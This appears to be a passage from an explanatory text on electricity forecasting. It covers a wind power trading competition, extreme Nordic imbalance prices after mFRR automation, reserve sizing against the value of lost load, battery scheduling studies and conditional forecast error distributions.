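The competition scored forecasts by pinball loss, averaged over nine quantiles from 10% to 90%. This score evaluates the whole predictive distribution, while the revenue formula depends only on the mean. The rankings by pinball loss and by revenue were similar near the top but not identical.

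| Team | Pinball loss (MWh) | Forecasting rank | Revenue (£m) | Trading rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVK | 22.18 | 1 | 88.88 | 1 |
| UI BUD | 23.18 | 2 | 88.07 | 4 |
| Rnt | 24.64 | 3 | 88.29 | 2 |
| GEB (Pu and colleagues) | 25.16 | 4 | 88.18 | 3 |
| BridgeForCast | 25.34 | 5 | 87.67 | 6 |
| LSEG Power Team | 25.74 | 6 | 85.71 | 13 |
| sukantabasu | 27.04 | 7 | 87.83 | 5 |
| Ihubex | 29.22 | 12 | 87.64 | 7 |

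Among the better forecasters, each 1 MWh reduction in pinball loss was associated with about £180,000 more revenue over the three months (95% confidence interval £110,000 to £250,000). Browell and colleagues excluded outliers and every team with a loss above 31 MWh, so the relationship may be looser for teams in general. One unranked team, ReWind, had more than twice the winner's pinball loss and still earned £87.50 million.

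Some of the difference came from how teams traded. SVK, GEB and Ihubex each earned over £500,000 more than they would have by always offering their median forecast. By the regression estimate, a team would have needed to improve its forecast by more than 10% to gain as much. SVK calculated the best offer in hindsight for each past half-hour, then trained a model to predict that offer directly from its output forecasts, the calendar and average prices.

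Rnt finished second with a different strategy, usually offering its median forecast, which came from its own AI weather models. Browell and colleagues suggest that Rnt's errors were less correlated with those of the rest of the market, so its shortfalls were less likely to coincide with high imbalance prices. RMSE doesn't measure this correlation or its effect on imbalance costs.

Even the winner had only a small edge in predicting prices. SVK's imbalance was in the profitable direction in 51.5% of half-hours, compared with 48.9% for Rnt. SVK made money because small gains added up over more than 4,000 half-hours, but it took more risk. It lost at least £591 in each of its worst 5% of half-hours, compared with at least £43 for Rnt. Most of the teams that traded on the spread sold slightly more than they produced, which usually earned a little but occasionally meant buying power back when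 the whole system was short.

A team with perfect volume forecasts and no view on prices would have earned £92.0 million, about £3 million more than the winner. A team that also knew every price in advance would have earned £105.2 million. So most of the winner's shortfall came from uncertainty about prices, which better wind or solar forecasts alone could not have removed.

These results cover only three months, and a damaged cable limited Hornsea 1's output throughout. The competition also left out intraday trading, which lets real traders correct their positions as newer forecasts arrive. Better day-ahead forecasts might be worth less to a company that can make these corrections cheaply.

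### The Nordic market after March 2025

A change in how Nordic grid operators balance the system made a surplus extremely expensive at times. On 4 March 2025, the operators of Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden automated their joint market for manual frequency restoration reserve (mFRR), which companies provide by raising or lowering output or consumption on request. Prices in this market largely determine the imbalance price, which reached −€10,000 per MWh in three of Sweden's four price zones on 23 March, according to Shinde (2025) in *15 minute resolution in power markets*.

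At a negative price, a company with a surplus has to pay for it. A wind farm producing 100 MW more than it sold would owe €1 million for an hour at −€10,000 per MWh, or €250,000 for a quarter-hour. It would also have missed the chance to sell that power day-ahead. A farm that was 100 MW short for the same hour would have received €1 million. Under-forecasting output therefore lost money and over-forecasting it made money, the reverse of the usual example.

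An earlier price of −€10,000, on 9 March, was a mistake. Svenska kraftnät, the Swedish grid operator, explains in *Incorrect price in the mFRR Energy Activation Market on March 9th* that the calculation used too low a capacity for a link between Sweden and Denmark. The algorithm activated more bids than necessary, which pushed the price down. A rerun gave −€500, according to Shinde.

Prices also spiked upward. Montel's *A new chapter for Nordic grid balancing* reports that the imbalance price in western Denmark rose to nearly €5,000 for an hour on 6 March. A trader who had responded to the negative prices by always overselling would eventually have had to cover a shortfall at a price like that.

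### Why the prices became so extreme

Before automation, human operators let opposite imbalances across the whole region cancel and often did nothing about a small remainder. The algorithm runs every 15 minutes on a forecast of each zone's imbalance and acts on small imbalances as well as large ones. In a trial the grid operators presented in Nordic Balancing Model's *Shadow Operation of the new nordic mFRR energy activation market* (2024), the share of time without any mFRR activation fell from 13% to 0.1%.

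The algorithm also cancels opposite imbalances only when that is the cheapest solution. In the presentation's example, zone A has a day-ahead price of €25 and is short by 51 MW. Zone B has a day-ahead price of €75 and is long by 50 MW. The line from A to B is full.

A human operator would have sent 50 MW less from A to B and activated 1 MW in A. The algorithm instead raises output in A by 51 MW, for which the grid operators pay generators €30 per MWh, and lowers output in B by 50 MW, for which generators pay the grid operators €70 per MWh. Cheap power from A continues to replace expensive power in B, so the grid operators are €2,000 an hour better off. But both zones now have an imbalance price that differs from the day-ahead price. In the trial, the algorithm raised output in some places while lowering it in others in 77% of quarter-hours, compared with 21% under human operators.

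As a result, the imbalance price in almost every quarter-hour was based on activated reserve, and a very small activation could set the price for everyone. eSett's second-quarter review, *Nordic Electricity Market* (2025), found that 90% of prices stayed within reasonable bounds, but the highest 5% and lowest 5% became much more extreme.

Limited transmission capacity made the problem worse. The algorithm can use only the capacity that grid operators have declared in advance, and a new method for the day-ahead market was already using more of the grid. If a zone can't import more reserve, the price depends on the few bids inside it, and the last few megawatts can be very expensive.

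*Analyse av prisspikre i mFRR EAM og aktuelle tiltak* (2026), by the Norwegian grid operator Statnett, examined every quarter-hour with an imbalance price above €1,000 between 4 March 2025 and 1 March 2026. There were 95, about 0.3% of the total, and 92 were in the two northernmost of Norway's five zones. All 95 involved a need for more power. But Statnett counted only high positive prices, so its figures don't show how often a surplus was expensive.

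Statnett estimated that another 50 MW of import capacity or moderately priced bids would have prevented about half of the spikes. Unusually large imbalances contributed to 54% of the spikes, and the rest occurred when imbalances were within the normal range. Statnett's own forecasts also contributed. In about 13% of cases, it had ordered at least 50 MW more reserve than it needed, and in about 10% a more accurate order would have kept the price below €1,000. When a grid operator over-forecasts a shortage, it can therefore raise the cost of everyone else's forecast errors.

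Wind farms had limited ways to avoid these costs. In *Hørte du om den måske største krise for VE i Norden?* (Rikke, 2026), a regulatory specialist at the Danish energy company EWII says that the costs led developers to stop projects and that some wind farms went bankrupt. The specialist adds that electricity prices were also very low in 2025, so imbalance costs weren't the only reason. The Danish minister told parliament that the government could calculate average costs but not the effect on a particular wind farm, which depends on its contracts, forecasts and trading strategy.

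### Fixes, and the position in 2026

Denmark was the first to make the algorithm ignore small imbalances. From 2 June 2025, its grid operator, Energinet, stopped ordering mFRR for imbalances below 25 MW so that tiny activations would no longer set the price. Energinet also began to buy less of a faster, automatic reserve when the price passed a certain limit.

Norway introduced a similar price limit for mFRR on 16 April 2026. Statnett now buys the last 30 MW it wants in each zone, or 40 MW in the far north, only if the price is below €1,000. It soon saw cases where the limit led to much lower imbalance prices. In May it added a Danish-style threshold for small imbalances, though it expects this mainly to reduce how often generators start and stop, not to prevent price spikes.

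Fingrid's *Change in determining the imbalance price for balance responsible parties* (2026) announced that from 1 June Finland's imbalance price would be a volume-weighted average of the two reserve prices when both types of reserve were working in the same direction. Previously the more extreme of the two applied, so a small amount of expensive reserve could set the price for all imbalances.

Settlement data suggest that imbalance prices have eased but not returned to their earlier levels. eSett's *Nordic Electricity Market* for the first quarter of 2026 reports regular price spikes in all four countries. Cold weather in January and February produced the highest imbalance prices in recent years. The second-quarter edition reports that prices above €1,000 and €5,000 were less common than in 2025. In October 2026, the EWII specialist in Rikke's *Hvordan blev den måske største krise for VE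 i Norden stoppet?* (2026) said that Danish prices could still reach several thousand euros, but only when the system was under strain. Before the changes, they had rarely passed €500.

Negative prices remain a risk for anyone with a surplus. eSett's *Nordic Electricity Market Q4 2025* reports that they became more common in every country during 2025 and applied in over 40% of settlement periods in Finland. They were less frequent in early 2026 and became more frequent again in the second quarter, but remained less common than during much of 2025.

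Frequent small differences between the day-ahead and imbalance prices can have the opposite sign from rare large ones, which makes it hard for a seller to tell which error costs less. If the day-ahead price is €20 above the imbalance price in 99.7% of quarter-hours but €5,000 below it in the other 0.3%, the expected spread is about +€5, so overselling pays on average. If the rare difference is €7,000 instead, the expected spread is about −€1 and overselling loses money. A seller with a few months of data can't reliably distinguish these two cases. Without a good estimate of the spread, the seller has little reason to bias a forecast in either direction. The safest way to reduce costs is then to make the errors smaller, and an ordinary accuracy score is a reasonable guide to that.

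Some companies seem to have reduced their imbalances. In Denmark, total imbalance volumes were 29% lower in the second quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and eSett thinks more volatile prices probably contributed. Volumes fell by only 1% in Finland and hardly changed in Sweden, so high prices don't always have this effect. The grid also became more stable. The EWII specialist, citing Energinet, says its frequency was outside the normal range for about 5,000 minutes in 2025, down from a typical 10,000.

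### Deliberate imbalance

The best offer in the British competition often created a deliberate imbalance. A team that expected a spread of £7 sold 50 MWh more than it expected to produce. Real traders may not have this freedom. Rules that make companies financially responsible for imbalances don't forbid them, but grid operators generally want companies to submit schedules they intend to keep.

Nordic grid operators complained in their 2024 presentation that companies often bought more power than they needed, to avoid being short when the price was high, and said that companies "should not do this". The old settlement prices had encouraged it. Suppose a retailer expected its customers to use 100 MWh and bought 110. Operators would often cancel its surplus against another company's shortage, and the imbalance price would then equal the day-ahead price. The retailer got back what it had paid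 for the extra 10 MWh, so over-forecasting demand cost it nothing and protected it against a shortage. In newsvendor terms, the best quantile was as high as the retailer could go.

The grid operators expected automation to remove this incentive. When the algorithm lowers output in a zone with a surplus, the imbalance price there falls below the day-ahead price, and the retailer loses money on its extra purchase. But the Nordic region as a whole still had a net surplus in the last quarter of 2025, much as it had a year earlier.

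Sweden is considering a more direct remedy. In June 2026, Svenska kraftnät (2026) presented the option of an incentive component, which would raise or lower the imbalance price to the day-ahead price in some situations. If a zone is short but its imbalance price is below the day-ahead price, a company that has oversold profits even though it worsened the shortage. Raising the imbalance price to the day-ahead price would remove that profit.

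A deliberate imbalance can help to balance the system. The imbalance price is usually high when the system is short, so if a company correctly predicts a high price and holds back some of its output from the day-ahead market, it will usually have a surplus when the operator needs one. The competition suggests that such predictions are often wrong. Even SVK, which had the best record, ended up on the profitable side of the market only slightly more than half the time. In most of the other half-hours, a company trading the same way would have added to the imbalance that the operator had to correct.

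## Backup: sizing reserves and charging batteries

Traders' forecasts always leave some imbalance, which the grid operator has to correct with reserve it arranged before knowing the size of the error. Reserve costs money even when the operator doesn't use it, because a power station can't sell power from capacity it keeps free.

### Upward and downward reserve

Upward reserve covers shortages caused by over-forecast output, under-forecast demand or a breakdown. It comes from power stations running below full output, batteries that can discharge and customers who will use less. Downward reserve covers surpluses, and comes from stations running above their minimum output and batteries with room to charge.

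The operator therefore has to choose separate amounts of upward and downward reserve. These would be equal only by coincidence, because running out of upward reserve costs far more than running out of downward reserve, and the largest shortages and surpluses may differ in size.

The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, ran short of upward capacity several times in 2025. On 10 March, over-forecast wind and falling solar output left it with too few plants that could increase output quickly. Potomac Economics, which monitors MISO's market, estimates in its *IMM Quarterly Report* (2025) that a price reflecting the shortage would have been $3,500 per MWh for 20 minutes. The company also attributes a 40-minute reserve shortage on 28 July to large errors in forecasts of both demand and renewable output.

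Grid operators would need flexible plant even with a perfect forecast. Milton (2026), in *IMM Quarterly Report*, records that in autumn 2025 MISO's wind and solar output fell by as much as 10,879 MW within an hour and rose by as much as 8,759 MW. Solar capacity had grown by 47% in a year, which made the evening rise in net demand steeper, and reserve shortages doubled. During one shortage, on 25 September, prices averaged $3,150 per MWh for 40 minutes. When Potomac Economics reran MISO's scheduling software with a higher minimum for one type of reserve, the software recommended over 1,200 MW of extra commitments, which would have halved the length and severity of the high prices.

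### How much to hold

Let c be the cost of holding 1 MW of upward reserve for an hour, V the value of lost load, X the shortfall in that hour and R the amount of reserve. The expected cost is

c × R + V × E[max(X − R, 0)]

Another megawatt of reserve costs c whatever happens. It saves V if the shortfall turns out to be larger than R, and nothing otherwise. The operator should keep adding reserve until the cost equals the expected saving:

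c = V × P(X > R), or P(X > R) = c / V

In words, the chance of needing more reserve should equal the cost of reserve divided by the value of lost load. This is the newsvendor rule again, with the quantile at 1 − c/V. (The formula leaves out the fuel that reserve burns when the operator uses it, which is cheap compared with lost load.)

If reserve costs 10 per MW and lost load costs 10,000 per MWh, the chance of running out of reserve should be 0.1%, or about nine hours a year. The same rule applies to surpluses, with different prices. If downward reserve costs 2.50 per MW and each megawatt-hour of surplus the operator can't absorb costs 50, the chance of running out should be 5%, 50 times as high.

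### The far tail

The operator needs the distribution of errors to turn these chances into megawatts. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 MW. They then exceed 309 MW in 0.1% of hours, so the operator should hold 309 MW of upward reserve.

Now suppose the errors follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has more very small and very large errors than a normal distribution. When scaled to the same standard deviation, and so to the same RMSE, the errors exceed 590 MW in 0.1% of hours, and the operator needs nearly twice as much reserve. MAE is even more misleading, because it is lower for the forecast that needs more reserve. It is 64 MW for the t distribution and 80 MW for the normal one.

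For downward reserve, by contrast, the operator needs more if the errors are normal (164 MW at a 5% chance of running out) than if they follow the t distribution (136 MW). An operator who sets both upward and downward reserve at a fixed multiple of RMSE will therefore hold the wrong amount in at least one direction.

The table shows the expected hourly cost of upward reserve and load shedding under each distribution.

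| Reserve (MW) | Chance of a shortage, normal errors | Cost, normal errors | Chance of a shortage, t errors | Cost, t errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 309 | 0.1% | 3,400 | 0.64% | 13,600 |
| 590 | Almost zero | 5,900 | 0.1% | 8,900 |

An operator who wrongly assumes that forecast errors are normally distributed will be short in about 56 hours a year instead of nine, and will overpay by about 4,700 an hour. One who wrongly assumes the t distribution will overpay by about 2,500 an hour.

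It is hard to tell from past errors which assumption is right. A year of hourly forecasts contains only about nine errors beyond the 0.1% level, and several may come from the same storm. Ten years of forecasts contain more, but the older ones come from a time when the grid had fewer solar panels and forecasts were less accurate. Blackouts are even less help. ACER's *Security of EU electricity supply* (2025), a report by the EU agency for energy regulators, found that customers lost power for less than two hours a year on average between 2021 and 2024, and that inadequate supply caused none of these interruptions.

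The ratio of RMSE to MAE roughly indicates how heavy the tails of the errors are. It is 1.57 for this t distribution, so the average of 1.35 in the review of wind forecasting papers puts real wind errors somewhere between this and the normal case. But the ratio is based mostly on ordinary hours, so it is a poor guide to the worst nine hours of the year. Some operators vary their reserve with the weather and the time of day, which helps if they can recognise risky hours in advance.

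Reserve also has to cover breakdowns, and adding the two requirements can be wasteful. Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 100 MW and losses from breakdowns vary around their average with a standard deviation of 75 MW. If both are normal and independent, their sum has a standard deviation of 125 MW, and the operator needs 386 MW to cover it. Sizing reserve for each separately and adding the results would give 541 MW. But during Winter Storm Elliott, the same cold weather caused both the under-forecasts and many of the breakdowns. In conditions like those, even 541 MW may be too low.

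### Values of lost load in use

Any fixed reliability target implies a value of lost load. If reserve costs 10 per MW, an operator who accepts a shortage in 0.5% of hours is implicitly valuing lost load at 2,000 per MWh. Most official values are much higher, and they vary widely.

In Great Britain, the most commonly used value of lost load is £23,575 per MWh in 2025 prices, from a 2011 study. A new survey for the network companies, NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain*, puts it at £23,271. Customers now ask for less compensation for a short power cut, perhaps because more of their devices have batteries, but they also use less electricity, so the cost per megawatt-hour has hardly changed.

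Texas values electricity lost in an outage at $35,000 per MWh for planning, according to ERCOT's *Trending Topic Reliability Standard* (2024). The figure comes from a customer survey in Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024) and applies to a one-hour outage across the whole ERCOT region. Utility Dive reported that the regulator's staff had recommended $30,000 because small businesses use little electricity but push up the average. Sergici explains in *Value of Lost Load (VOLL) Study for the ERCOT Region* that an outage costs each small business a moderate amount, but the cost per MWh is very large because the business would have used so little electricity.

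MISO's value of lost load was much lower, at $3,500 per MWh, until federal regulators approved an increase to $10,000 (Cook, 2025, *FERC Approves Increase in MISO Value of Lost Load to $10K*). MISO uses its value for a different purpose than Texas does. It helps set the market price of energy and reserves when supply is insufficient (MISO, 2024).

The choice of value matters much more if large errors are common. The next table applies the reserve rule to three of these values, with reserve at $10 per MW and a standard deviation of 100 MW as before.

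| Value of lost load ($/MWh) | Chance of a shortage | Reserve, normal errors (MW) | Reserve, t errors (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 0.29% | 276 | 411 |
| 10,000 | 0.10% | 309 | 590 |
| 35,000 | 0.03% | 344 | 901 |

A tenfold increase in the value of lost load raises the reserve by only 25% if errors are normal, but more than doubles it if they follow the t distribution. An operator that knows its errors are close to normal can therefore use a rough estimate of that value. An operator with fat-tailed errors needs good estimates of both the value and the tail, which are hard to obtain.

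EU countries use the value of lost load for longer-term planning too. They compare it with the cost of new entry, the annual revenue that a new power station or other resource would need per megawatt of capacity. The planning rule, which Eurelectric's *ENTSO-E Proposal for VoLL, CONE and RS Methodology* (2020) sets out, is

target hours of shortage per year = cost of new entry / value of lost load

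This is the reserve rule in annual form. Holding reserve all year at 10 per MW per hour costs 87,600 per MW. Dividing that by 10,000 gives 8.76 hours, or 0.1% of the year. Elia (2024), the Belgian grid operator, treats the target as an upper bound, beyond which more shortages would leave society worse off. Eurelectric, which represents the electricity industry, had serious concerns about the formula and wanted a clear distinction between a target calculated from these two estimates and the reliability standard a government chooses.

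### Objections to a single figure

The estimates depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Reichl, Rusch and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of the EU methodology for electricity adequacy metrics*, compared the values EU countries reported and found a gap of €62,000 per MWh between the highest and the lowest. Adjusting for inflation, price levels and how much electricity each economy uses cut the gap to €35,000, but these factors explained only about 40% of the variation.

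Differences in method probably explain much of the rest. Some surveys ask what customers would pay to avoid an outage, while others ask what compensation they would accept for one, which consistently gives higher answers. This choice alone can change the result fivefold, according to ACER's *Security EU Electricity supply 2024* (2024). Reichl and colleagues found that no country had fully followed the common EU method. Kapeller, Kulawik and colleagues (2026) also found substantial deviations in the 13 countries they examined. The European Commission has since asked ACER to supply the values of lost load itself. In July 2026, ACER's *Public consultation on economic input data for European electricity system modelling* (2026) settled the figures for the cost of new capacity but did not include values of lost load.

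Even a perfect survey would not give one figure that suits every outage, because the cost depends on who loses power, when, for how long and with how much warning. Six of the countries in Reichl and colleagues' comparison weighted each group of customers by its share of consumption rather than its share of the load that operators would cut. If an operator would cut factories first, the cost to households should get little weight.

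NERA questions whether a value per megawatt-hour makes sense. Suppose a household would pay £10 to avoid an hour's outage in winter and £8 in summer, and would have used 1 kWh in the winter hour and 0.5 kWh in the summer one. Dividing these amounts by the electricity use gives a value of lost load of £10 per kWh in winter and £16 in summer, even though the winter outage is worse for the household. NERA found this pattern in its survey. An operator who sized reserve with these seasonal figures would hold too much in summer relative to winter.

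Electricity North West's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025) starts from the usual value and adds household costs that arise only in long outages. The usual value also treats ten short outages and one long one as equally bad if customers lose the same amount of energy. The Texas Administrative Code deals with this by setting separate limits: an average of one shortage every ten years, a duration of less than 12 hours with a 1% tolerance, and a limit on how much load operators shed.

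Customers could instead decide how much reliability to buy. *The Challenges of Incorporating Consumer Reliability Preferences* (2024) argues that this could improve welfare, because each customer knows the cost of its own outages better than a planner does. However, it lists several obstacles, including transaction costs and the fact that customers can't opt out of paying for shared capacity. A factory with its own generator comes closest to making this choice, because it can apply the reserve rule using its own cost of lost production rather than the official value.

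### How errors carry over through storage

A gas turbine that covers a shortage at six o'clock can also cover one at seven, but a battery may be empty by then. With battery backup, the cost of a forecast error therefore depends partly on what happens next.

Suppose a town can import up to 100 MW and has a battery holding 20 MWh. The operator expects demand of 110 MW in each of the next two hours and plans to take 10 MWh from the battery in each. Demand in the first hour is 120 MW, so the battery supplies 20 MWh and runs out. In the second hour demand is 110 MW, as forecast, but the operator has to shed 10 MW of load. An hourly accuracy score would show an error in the first hour and none in the second, when customers lost power. If demand in the second hour had been 95 MW, the same first-hour error would have caused no load shedding.

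Forecast errors can also affect decisions made hours earlier. If the operator underestimates evening demand, it may not charge the battery at noon, when power is cheap. By the time the mistake becomes clear, it may be too late to recharge.

The battery's charge level also affects which error is worse. A nearly full battery can cover a shortage but has little room for a surplus, and a nearly empty one has the opposite problem. *Frequency-Calibrated Decision-Focused Learning for BESS Dispatch Under Renewable Uncertainty* (Meng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with German wind and solar data. Its cost function assigns the same cost to each megawatt of shortage or surplus that remains after the battery has acted, so any difference in cost between errors of equal size comes from their timing and the battery's limits.

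Training the forecast on this cost instead of on accuracy reduced the cost of forecast errors by 24%. Meng and colleagues also used their model to identify the periods in which the forecast most affected the battery's operating cost. Changing the forecast in these periods altered that cost 2.84 times as much, on average, as changing it in the least important periods. A loss function with one price for over-forecasts and another for under-forecasts would not capture this difference between periods.

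### The Milan microgrid study

A microgrid is a small local network with its own generation or storage, usually linked to the main grid. In *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty* (October 2026), Saleptsis, Mussetta and colleagues tested whether forecasts trained on operating cost could improve battery scheduling in a microgrid at the Politecnico di Milano.

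The site has 23.5 kW of solar panels and a battery with 35 kWh of usable storage. Demand comes from charging electric cars and peaks at 25 kW. Saleptsis and colleagues simulated the microgrid using solar output recorded at the site. For demand, they scaled down records from 52 charging stations in an American workplace car park.

Each simulated day had two stages:

1. The day before, an optimiser used forecasts of demand and solar output to choose how much the battery would charge or discharge in each quarter-hour. It aimed for the lowest bill and treated the forecasts as certain.
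2. On the day, the battery followed this schedule whatever happened. The microgrid could correct errors only by changing its trade with the main grid, curtailing solar output or shedding load.

Power from the main grid cost an average of €0.23 per kWh, and the microgrid could sell its surplus for €0.11. The penalty for shedding load or curtailing solar output was €4 per kWh. The battery began each day with the same amount of energy, so errors could carry over from hour to hour but not from day to day.

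Saleptsis and colleagues trained two neural networks, one for demand and one for solar output, on 320 days of data and used another 80 days to decide when to stop training. They trained one version of each network to minimise squared error, and a second version first to minimise squared error and then to minimise the microgrid's actual operating cost. They tested every combination on a further 64 days, first with a 40 kW link to the main grid and then with an 18 kW link.

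| Demand forecast trained on | Solar forecast trained on | Cost, 40 kW link (€) | Unserved energy, 40 kW link (kWh) | Cost, 18 kW link (€) | Unserved energy, 18 kW link (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Squared error | 1,887 | 20 | 2,859 | 279 |
| Squared error | Cost | 1,854 | 12 | 2,390 | 151 |
| Cost | Squared error | 1,818 | 0 | 2,087 | 68 |
| Cost | Cost | 1,815 | 0 | 1,984 | 34 |
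| Perfect forecast | Perfect forecast | 1,755 | 0 | 1,772 | 0 |

With the 40 kW link, training both forecasts on cost reduced total cost by 3.8%, although the demand forecast's MAE rose from 1.945 to 2.408 kW. With the 18 kW link, total cost fell by 30.6% and unserved energy by 88%, while the demand MAE rose to 2.101 kW. The solar forecast also became less accurate in both cases. Most of the saving came from the demand forecast, which learned to overestimate demand at critical times so that the battery would have enough energy.

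With perfect forecasts, the narrower link added only €17 to the bill. But it raised the cost of errors in forecasts trained on squared error from €132 to €1,088, because the microgrid could no longer import enough power to cover a shortage.

With the 40 kW link, forecasts trained on cost led to lower costs than those trained on squared error on only 24 of the 64 days, but they avoided the most expensive mistakes. With the 18 kW link, where mistakes were more common, they led to lower costs on 46 days.

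The result for the 40 kW link is less convincing than it looks. Demand never exceeded 25 kW, so the link alone could always have met it. The microgrid shed load only because the battery was charging and, under the rules, could not stop. A real operator would have paused charging. Penalties for the 20 kWh of unserved energy came to €81, more than the €71 saving. Without them, the forecasts trained on squared error would have been about €10 cheaper.

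Demand could exceed the 18 kW link's import limit, so some shortages were unavoidable without energy from the battery. Even so, letting the operator revise the schedule during the day would probably have prevented some of the load shedding, and Saleptsis and colleagues acknowledge that such adjustments could improve performance.

The assumed penalty of €4 per kWh affects the size of the saving more than whether there is one. With the 18 kW link, the forecasts trained on cost raised other costs by €108 but cut unserved energy by 246 kWh, so they would have been cheaper overall at any penalty above about €0.44 per kWh. The assumed penalty, equivalent to €4,000 per MWh, is well below the official values in Britain and Texas. The true cost of an interruption at this site might be even lower, since most drivers can wait an hour for their car to charge. The equal penalty for curtailment is harder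 to justify, since the solar power would have sold for only €0.11 per kWh.

The study covers one site and about two months of test days. Even the more accurate demand forecast had an MAE of 41% of average demand, so there was a lot to gain from guarding against errors. A larger site, where individual drivers' habits average out, might gain less.

Saleptsis and colleagues also left out the most obvious alternatives, which were to give the optimiser a high quantile of demand or have it keep a few kilowatt-hours in the battery as reserve. The schedules based on squared error had no margin for forecast errors. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a battery on a weak grid link needs a margin, but it can't show whether training on cost provides one better than a simple reserve would.

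## Error distributions that depend on the situation

The safety margin a grid operator or battery owner needs depends on how wrong today's forecast might be. That can be very different from the average error, because a settled day is easier to forecast than one with a storm approaching. An operator who can tell beforehand which kind of day to expect can hold less reserve on settled days and more when a storm is approaching.

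A conditional error distribution is the distribution of forecast errors in a given situation, such as a forecast level, an hour of the day or a type of weather. An overall error histogram pools the errors from every situation. If P(s) is the probability of situation s, the histogram is

p(e) = Σ P(s) × p(e | s)

Many different sets of conditional distributions produce the same histogram, so the histogram alone doesn't reveal which situations the large errors came from.

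A predictive distribution gives probabilities for the outturn rather than the error, and the forecaster issues it in advance for one particular hour. A forecaster can easily convert either distribution into the other, because the outturn is the forecast minus the error. If the forecast is 60 MW and 5% of past errors in similar conditions were above +15 MW, the outturn has a 5% chance of being below 45 MW. A forecaster can also derive a predictive distribution directly from weather models and use past errors to check it.

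### Calm and volatile days

Suppose a wind forecast's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 MW on 90% of days and 50 MW on the other 10%. The operator wants enough upward reserve to cover the error in 99% of hours.

The pooled variance is 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 2,500 = 272.5, which gives an RMSE of 16.5 MW. If the operator assumes that all errors follow one normal distribution, the margin is 2.33 × 16.5 = 38 MW. On volatile days the error exceeds that margin in 22% of hours.

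An operator who replaced the normal curve with an accurate histogram and read the 99% quantile from it would hold 64 MW and meet the target over the year as a whole. But every failure would fall on a volatile day, when the margin would be too small in one hour out of ten.

| Method | Margin on calm days (MW) | Margin on volatile days (MW) | Average margin (MW) | Hours not covered, volatile days | Shortfall not covered (MWh per 100 hours) |
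|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal curve fitted to all errors | 38 | 38 | 38 | 22% | 64 |
| 99% quantile of all errors | 64 | 64 | 64 | 10% | 24 |
| Separate margin for each type of day | 12 | 116 | 22 | 1% | 3 |

Using a separate margin for each type of day takes about a third as much reserve as the single 64 MW margin and leaves about an eighth as much shortfall uncovered. Both margins are set for a 1% risk, which is right if reserve and lost load cost the same on both types of day.

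The saving depends on recognising volatile days in advance. If the operator can identify only half of them, the days that look calm will include some with very large errors. The 99% error quantile for calm-looking days then rises from 12 MW to 44 MW, and the average margin rises from 22 MW to 48 MW. A conditional error distribution therefore depends partly on what the forecaster knows. Better warning of volatile days would cut the cost of reserve even if every forecast, and so the RMSE, stayed the same.

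### Wind forecasts near zero and near full output

The range of possible errors in a wind forecast depends on the forecast itself, because a wind farm's output has limits. A 100 MW farm produces between 0 and 100 MW, so if the forecast is f, the error (forecast minus outturn) is between f − 100 and f. With a forecast of 95 MW, the outturn can be at most 5 MW higher but up to 95 MW lower. With a forecast of 5 MW, it can be up to 95 MW higher but at most 5 MW lower.

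The turbines add to this effect. At moderate wind speeds, output rises steeply with the wind, so a small error in the predicted speed causes a large error in predicted output. In strong wind the turbines already produce their maximum, so a small error makes little difference. In a severe storm they shut down to prevent damage, and output can drop from full to zero. Pinson and colleagues therefore expect a good forecasting method to give a different range of outcomes when the predicted wind speed is zero than when it is close to the shutdown speed.

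Suppose a storm is approaching the 100 MW farm, which has a 95% chance of running at full output and a 5% chance of shutting down. The mean forecast is 95 MW, so the error will be either −5 MW or +95 MW. The forecast is unbiased and its RMSE is 21.8 MW. Using the forecast plus or minus the RMSE as the likely range would be misleading, because the upper end would be about 117 MW, more than the farm can produce.

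Now suppose the weather is still, with a 5% chance that strong wind will arrive early. The mean forecast is 5 MW, and the error will be either +5 MW or −95 MW. The RMSE is again 21.8 MW and the bias zero. But to cover 99% of shortages, the operator needs 95 MW of upward reserve in the first case and only 5 MW in the second. If the two situations are equally common, the histogram of all errors is symmetric and its 99% quantile is 95 MW. An operator who set reserves by that quantile would hold 90 MW more than needed in half of all hours.

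### Two ways to sort past forecasts

Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A General Framework for Forecast Verification*, start from the joint distribution of forecasts and outturns, which gives the probability of each combination. If f is the forecast and a the actual value, this distribution can be split in two ways:

p(f, a) = p(a | f) × p(f)

p(f, a) = p(f | a) × p(a)

The calibration-refinement factorisation combines how often the forecaster issues each forecast with how often each outturn follows that forecast. The likelihood-base rate factorisation combines how often each outturn occurs with how often each forecast precedes that outturn.

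The following table shows 100 days of demand forecasts. The forecaster predicts either 35 GW or 45 GW, and demand turns out to be 30, 40 or 50 GW.

| Forecast | Days with 30 GW | Days with 40 GW | Days with 50 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 GW | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 45 GW | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The rows give the first factorisation. After a forecast of either 35 GW or 45 GW, demand was 5 GW lower half the time and 5 GW higher the other half, so neither forecast is biased. The columns give the second factorisation. The forecast was 5 GW too low on all 25 days when demand reached 50 GW, and 5 GW too high on all 25 days when demand was 30 GW.

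An operator choosing tomorrow's reserve needs the rows, because it knows the forecast but not the outturn. The columns show other things, such as how often the forecaster gave the higher forecast before a day of very high demand. In this example, the higher forecast came before every such day but was still too low each time.

Someone who looked only at the days with the highest demand would conclude that the forecaster was biased. A rival who added 5 GW to every forecast would have no errors on those days. But over all 100 days, the rival's forecasts would be 5 GW too high on average, and their RMSE would be 7.1 GW, compared with an RMSE of 5 GW for the original forecasts.

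Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) call this problem the forecaster's dilemma, in a paper of the same name. If the public judges forecasters only on disasters that happened, their best strategy is to always predict disaster, because nobody checks the days with false alarms.

The same problem affects investigations of blackouts. FERC and NERC examined Winter Storm Elliott because it had caused a crisis, so the forecasts for those days were likely to be worse than forecasts for cold days in general. That selection probably doesn't explain all of the average error, which was above 11%, but operators can't tell from this storm alone how large a margin they need in cold weather. A better test would include every day with a forecast below, say, −10°C, whether or not anything went wrong.

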